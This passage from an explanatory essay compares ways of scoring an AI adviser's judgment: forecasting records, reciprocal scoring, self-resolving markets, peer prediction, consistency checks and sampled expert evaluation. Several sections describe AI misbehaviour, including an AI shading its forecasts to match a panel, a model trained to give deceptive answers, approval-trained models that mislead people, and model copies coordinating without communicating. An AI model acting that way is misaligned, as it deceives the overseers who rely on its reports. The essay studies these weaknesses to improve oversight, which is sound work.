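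With the best way of summarising the earlier papers, at least one of GPT-4.1's forecasts matched a later paper 76% of the time, compared with 95% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's forecasts were much vaguer, averaging 6.5 on a 12-point scale of generality, against 3.6 for GPT-4.1. Across all the forecasts rated for generality, the most specific matched a later paper 21% of the time and the broadest 41%. Li and colleagues say they can't tell how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness.

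One remedy is to give more credit for unlikely matches. A match provides only $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.07$ bits of information if the idea is so broad that it has a 95% chance of matching something, compared with 4.3 bits if the chance is 5%. But somebody would have to estimate those chances, and people don't even agree on what counts as a match. In an earlier version of the experiment, agreement among human judges was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

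Li and colleagues point out that a match also doesn't show that the work was valuable. The work may only continue what the field was already doing. An adviser trained to predict uptake could learn to recommend whatever is fashionable.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In all three kinds of test, a supervisor learns how well an adviser did on past questions. Research advice matters most when a project is unlike earlier ones, so the supervisor needs to know whether an adviser with a good record will also do well on unfamiliar questions. Forecasts of AI progress are a useful test of this, because people and AI systems with excellent records in other fields have made many of them.

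Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these famous mathematical problems. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

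On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. Yudkowsky said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

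Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares other forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
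| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitics, but they did worse than AI experts.

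#### A failure of method

One reading is that the habits behind good forecasting records in other fields fail in a new and fast-moving one. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives several reasons. Forecasters get little feedback on long-range questions, so they may rely on rules of thumb from short-range ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. They may also fail to think of what actually happens, and careful weighing of evidence can't make up for that.

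Expecting no change can also earn a better score for years than giving the correct probability. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says zero. After ten years, there is an 82% chance that the disaster hasn't happened and the forecaster who said zero has the better Brier score. A supervisor who relied on their records would probably pick that forecaster, even though the other one's probabilities were correct.

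#### A run of related misses

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. One reason for doubt is that the misses aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue can all be too low. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 20% chance to a surge in progress that would make ten of their forecasts too low. All ten will miss together one time in five. If the ten misses were independent, with a 20% chance each, this would happen about one time in ten million.

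Todd's account of his own errors fits this. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected these two mistakes.

Question rules can also make forecasters look more mistaken than they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains giving a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027. The question counts only solutions that the Clay Institute has recognised, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028.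 Mayland's 2% will almost certainly get an excellent score, even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

Some forecasts instead overestimated AI progress. Most of the measurable predictions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from test scores greatly overstate what AI does in practice. In one such projection, the tasks AI could reliably complete were 33 times as long as OpenAI measured in its own work. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

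These points make the run of misses less damning, but they don't explain why it lasted. Forecasters can miss a trend once through bad luck, but they should then adjust to it. Alexander says they have underestimated progress every year. If a surge had a 20% chance each year, independently of the last, three in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. More likely, many forecasters were slow to learn from their misses, and their records on elections and wars showed no sign of this.

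A forecaster's record on AI may not carry over to other fields either. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people predicted AI's capabilities well by taking trend lines seriously. In one widely praised set of predictions, the technical ones mostly held up, unlike most of the political and cultural ones.

### What a good record says about whether a project was worthwhile

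Suppose an AI adviser predicts experiments, finished projects and uptake very well, in the same field as the project it now recommends. This would still be useful for judging whether the project is worth doing, because the answer depends partly on the chance of success. If a project has a chance $p$ of working and a value $v$ if it works, and failure is worth nothing, its expected value is $pv$. Project A beats project B when

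$$\frac{v_B}{v_A} < \frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

If project A has an 80% chance of working and project B has a 30% chance, A is the better choice unless B would be worth more than 2.7 times as much. If each probability could be wrong by ten points, that threshold could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.5. A supervisor who thinks the projects are about equally valuable can safely choose A, and one who thinks B is worth ten times as much can choose B. If the supervisor thinks B is worth between 1.75 and 4.5 times as much, the forecasts aren't precise enough to determine which project is better.

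The adviser's forecasting record can't show that it judges the value of projects correctly. An adviser that recommended only small, safe projects could have an almost perfect record while the lab missed everything important. A project can be worth pursuing even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause on which his allies are spending heavily, and they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. He attributed these estimates to the question being outside the range where such systems are reliable. He could also have accepted the estimates and argued that a treaty would be valuable enough to justify the effort.

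Poor forecasts of success would also distort judgments of which research is worthwhile. Daily Baltic puts the cost of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem at $10 million or more. At $10 million an attempt, the expected cost per solution is $200 million if the chance of success is 5%, and $20 million if it is 50%. An adviser as pessimistic as the forecasters were about Millennium Problems might have advised against the project.

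As with policies, a research funder can test the adviser by funding some projects chosen at random and comparing them with the ones the adviser chose. Suppose reviewers' scores for finished projects have a standard deviation of one point. Detecting a half-point advantage would take about 63 projects in each group. Si and colleagues paid $2,700 per project, and at that rate the total would be about $340,000, which a large funder could afford.

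But the funder still has to decide what the reviewers should score. If they reward good results on standard tests, the experiment will favour an adviser that chooses projects to do well on those tests. And a random choice from a list of proposals can't reveal the value of a project nobody proposed.

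## Can a judgment be scored if no outcome ever arrives?

The town that builds a barrier never learns how moving the substation would have turned out, and the lab never learns what its abandoned projects would have produced. Without an outcome, a supervisor could still score an AI's judgment against other people's forecasts, a later and better-informed forecast, the AI's own answers to related questions, or a slow and careful evaluation. But an AI with superhuman judgment will sometimes be right when everyone else is wrong, and a score based on other people's views may penalize it for that.

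### Predicting a panel

Karger and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of mask mandates, wanted forecasts of policies' effects that no event could confirm. Their method, reciprocal scoring, splits skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to be accurate, the best way to match its median is to work out the right answer.

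The groups could also settle on an answer that takes no research. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero and win. But if one of them always does the research, and the other two know it, they have to do it too in order to match. This assumes that everyone who does the research reaches the same answer.

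The first of two studies used questions that resolved, so the researchers could check the method against actual outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win $100 for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a prize draw that did not depend on their forecasts. Each person gave a central estimate and four other points describing their uncertainty. The errors below are standardised so that the control group's average is zero, and lower is better.

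| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, all five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, people scored against the panel did about as well as people scored against the outcome (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. On all five points, the panel-scored group did significantly worse than the outcome-scored group (p = 0.03), and its advantage over the control group was about two thirds as large.

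This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel that is better than they are. With a superhuman AI, the supervisor would instead have to score a better forecaster against a worse panel.

The second study used questions that could never resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact with each other, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, more than 40,000, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent the fewest.

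Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. The evidence was weaker for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, though the order in the study was stricter than most real ones in the US.

Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, because they could read the same epidemiological models and news. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that forecasters could match the best published study of these policies by finding it and repeating its results. The forecasts that did resolve were also much too low. The median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual number had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters could still have been right about the policies, but nobody can check whether they were.

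### When the forecaster knows more than the panel

Suppose an AI correctly believes that a policy has a 70% chance of working, and expects the panel's median to be 30%. If reciprocal scoring penalizes it by the squared distance from the median, it expects a penalty of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for saying 70% and none for saying 30%. If the question could resolve and the AI were given a Brier score, saying 30% instead of 70% would worsen its expected score by the same 0.16. In this case, the incentive to misreport under reciprocal scoring is as large as the incentive to be honest under a proper score.

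Karger and colleagues' mathematical model allows for forecasters who also care about the truth. If a forecaster gives weight $\alpha$ to being right and weight $\pi$ to the prize for matching the panel, the best forecast is

$$\frac{\alpha \times 70\% + \pi \times 30\%}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

With three times as much weight on the prize, the forecaster says 40%. A bigger prize encourages more effort but also moves the forecast closer to the panel's. The researchers' own forecasters report honestly in this model because each has equally unbiased information, so their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at what the others will say. For an AI that knows what the panel has missed, those two guesses differ.

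Karger and colleagues give two replies to this objection. First, forecasters with strong track records have little reason to expect bias from one another. Second, large teams that share information will miss very little. If one forecaster has read an untranslated article, and each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

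Both replies work for an article that anyone could find. If the AI's insight is so hard that each person has only a 0.1% chance of reaching it, a team of 50 will miss it 95% of the time. Even if one person reaches it, they have to convince enough teammates to move the median.

Even forecasters with similar abilities faced some pressure to misreport. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%.

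A panel of equally capable AIs might share the insight, and then the AI could safely report 70%. But copies of one model would also share its mistakes, and each could predict the others' answers from its own. Karger and colleagues suggest anonymous teams to stop friends from coordinating their forecasts, but copies of a model can coordinate without communicating.

### Markets that settle themselves

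Another option is to score forecasters against people who will know more than they do. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's proposal for questions such as whether the US economy will be larger than China's in 2100. A market today would predict the price in a market five years from now, which would predict the price five years after that, and so on until 2100. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that requires no final outcome.

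They start from a problem with paying people to agree. Suppose two forecasters each get a private clue that is right 70% of the time, about an event with a 50% chance. The first forecaster's clue points to yes, so that forecaster believes 70%. The second forecaster's clue will also point to yes with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The first forecaster should therefore expect the second to say

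$$0.58 \times 70\% + 0.42 \times 30\% \approx 53\%.$$

Paying for closeness then rewards the first forecaster for saying 53%. If the second forecaster sees the first one's report before answering, the expected answer rises to 70%, as it should. But the first forecaster can then gain by exaggerating, because the rule pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one.

Srinivasan and colleagues' solution is to score forecasters against somebody who has seen so much other information that no single report makes much difference. Their market works like this:

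1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, and loses money for moving it further away.

If the previous forecast was $q$, the new one is $p$ and the final one is $r$, the payment is

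$$r\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Someone who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.16 if the market closes at 70% and loses 0.16 if it closes at 30%. If everyone repeats the same number, they all gain nothing, which removes one incentive to agree without thinking.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later forecasters, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs five assumptions:

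- All forecasters are rational and don't mind risk, and they all know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs about how likely the event is and how reliable each person's information is.
- Different information always leads to a different forecast, so others can work out from a forecast what its maker knew.
- Once we know the truth, one person's information tells us nothing about another's.
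- Nobody's information is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

The last two assumptions determine how long the market has to run. An honest forecaster can expect the final forecast to match their own belief, but a false report could shift it. If everyone's clue is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that 45 later clues will limit this shift to one percentage point, whatever the forecaster reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. If most clues are right 70% of the time but somebody might have one that is right 99% of the time, it is about 90.

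This design handles superior knowledge better than reciprocal scoring does, because later forecasters can see the AI's forecast and learn from it. But suppose the market is at 30% and the AI forecasts 70%. Under the payment formula, the AI makes money only if the final forecast is above 50%, so later forecasters have to move more than halfway towards its forecast. Under the assumptions they would, since they would know exactly how reliable the AI's information was. Real people would have to decide how far to trust the AI, which is the problem the supervisor started with. If they trust it too little and the market closes at 40%, the AI loses money and would have done better to repeat the 30%.

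### Weak models that score strong ones

Both methods belong to a family called peer prediction, which scores people's answers by comparing them with other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version for written answers from language models that doesn't require the answers to match. Two models answer the same question. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely the second model's answer is, both before and after reading the first model's. The first model's score is

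$$\ln P(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first answer}) - \ln P(\text{second answer}).$$

If reading the first answer raises the probability of the second from 0.2 to 0.5, the first model scores $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. The idea is that true and informative answers help predict other answers, because somebody who gets a hard problem right can often guess where others will go wrong.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using only these scores. The predicting model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than retraining with rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

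In other tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. The pattern also held for a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which had learned to mislead people without being told to.

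This result is encouraging for scalable oversight, because a widening gap between supervisor and adviser helped. But the method was far from reliable on single questions. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

The method also did much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Policy advice is probably more like the humanities than mathematics, because people start from different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that such disagreement weakens the method. They prove that a large and varied enough group of models can make up for it, provided the disagreement has limits.

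A model's score under this method depends on how many of the other models are deceptive. In a test with four models, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, deceptive models still scored worse when there were two of them, and results were mixed only when there were three. The proofs cover a model that deceives alone, but not models that collude.

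Peer prediction gives an AI no reward for having information that nobody else has, though it doesn't directly penalize this either. Suppose the predictor assigns a 50% chance that a second adviser will recommend the flood barrier. An answer that repeats the usual case for barriers might raise this to 80% and earn $\ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$. An original argument that no other adviser has thought of might leave it at 50% and earn nothing. The AI could earn more by also describing what the others are likely to get wrong, but that description would earn the same reward without the original argument.

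### Looking for contradictions

Consistency checks don't require comparing a model's answers with other people's views. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr look for sets of answers that can't all be right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the supervisor can't tell which.

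Fluri and colleagues tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Some changes to a position make no difference to who should win, such as swapping the two sides' pieces and whose turn it is, or rotating a board that has no pawns. They compared Leela's evaluations before and after such changes on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Among 200,000 rotated or reflected boards, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

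In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it gave Black no chance. A beginner could see that at least one evaluation was wrong without knowing which. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only three to seven. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random testing.

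Language models contradicted themselves much more often when forecasting. The table shows how often their answers differed from what consistency requires by more than 0.2, on measures from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
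| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are old, and newer ones are probably more consistent on the simple checks. GPT-4 improved least on conditional forecasts, the kind needed for policy advice.

The same approach works on judgments that have no outcome. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. A town could similarly check that its AI adviser doesn't withdraw support for a barrier when the only change is a higher chance of flooding.

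#### Why consistency isn't accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by how much a bettor could be sure of winning from it. If a model gives an event a probability $p$ and its opposite a probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

This is 0.04 if the model gives each of two opposite events 60%, and zero if the two probabilities add up to 100%.

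Models that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better. On one set of questions, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 for a check on conditional forecasts and 0.62 for all ten checks combined. It was only 0.14 for a check on the chance that at least one of two events would happen. Part of the correlation exists because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

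Paleka and colleagues found that making a model more consistent didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate. Their system asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

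A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks without knowing anything. A forecaster with strong opinions can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Forecaster B in the earlier example correctly gave half the events an 80% chance and the rest 20%. A forecaster who swapped the two groups would be just as consistent, because the probabilities for each event and its opposite would still add up to 100%, but would have a Brier score of 0.52, much worse than B's 0.16. Logic can rule out contradictory beliefs, but many different sets of beliefs are free of contradictions, and only evidence about the world can show which is right.

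Consistency checks don't penalise an AI for saying 70% when the panel says 30%, provided its other answers fit. They are therefore the least likely of these methods to penalise knowledge that others lack, but they can't distinguish it from a mistake that is consistent with the AI's other answers. A supervisor can use the checks to reject bad advice, but passing the checks is only a weak reason to accept advice.

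### Predicting a careful evaluation

A supervisor could instead have people investigate the question thoroughly. For example, a panel of engineers could spend a month on whether a town was right to build a barrier. At £20,000 per evaluation, doing this for 1,000 pieces of advice would cost £20 million. To reduce the cost, the AI can predict the panel's conclusion in every case before the supervisor picks 50 at random to evaluate, which would cost £1 million. Since the AI doesn't know which cases the supervisor will pick, it should do its best on all of them. Chen and colleagues' overworked teaching assistant used the same method, but here nobody has to carry out a bad policy to get a score.

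One exploratory project tested this with claims about the Industrial Revolution, such as whether Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's. Forecasters predicted what a trusted researcher would conclude about each claim, and the researcher then investigated a random selection of the claims. Forecasters from communities close to the researcher's did well, with a combined score roughly equal to that of someone who gave a 70% chance to things that turned out to be true. Paid online workers and the researcher's own first guesses scored about as badly as someone who gave such things a 5% chance.

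The method was not yet as cost-effective as paying the researcher, since each pound spent on the better forecasters reduced uncertainty by only about 73% as much. The project was also small. The researcher saw some of the forecasters' comments before reaching a conclusion, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were predicting. They may also have done well because they shared the researcher's biases.

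If the evaluators give probabilities, the supervisor needs far fewer questions, because those probabilities depend much less on luck than a 0-or-1 outcome does. Telling apart the two forecasters with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.05 took about 1,400 resolved questions, but it takes only about 100 evaluated questions if the evaluators' probabilities have a typical error of 0.10 that is unrelated to the forecasters' errors.

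The result can reverse if the errors are related. If the evaluators make exactly the same mistakes as the worse forecaster, that forecaster's penalty is zero, while the better forecaster's averages $0.05^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.0125$. More evaluations would make the supervisor more confident in the wrong forecaster.

The highest-scoring answer for the AI that correctly believes 70% depends on what the evaluators can learn in the time they have. If a quick panel would say 30% but a month's work would bring the engineers to 65%, the AI does best by saying 65%, which is close to the truth. If they would still say 30% after a month, the AI has the same reason to hide its knowledge as it had under reciprocal scoring. Careful evaluation therefore extends supervision only to knowledge that people can recognise with enough effort.

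As with research advice, an AI can have a good record on such predictions and still fail on the ones that matter most. Suppose it predicts whether a venture capitalist will invest in each of 100 start-ups after a full investigation. If it always predicts no, it could be right 99 times and miss the one company that would have earned more than all the others together.

The supervisor could ask the AI for both a prediction of the evaluators' conclusion and its own view. Someone who can accurately predict another person's opinion and still disagrees with it may know something that person doesn't. An AI that says "the evaluators will say 30%, but I think 70%" loses no reward by disagreeing, and the supervisor can send the largest disagreements for longer investigation. However, only the prediction is scored. If the AI then persuaded the evaluators that 70% was right, the supervisor still couldn't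 tell whether the AI had taught them something or talked them into a mistake.
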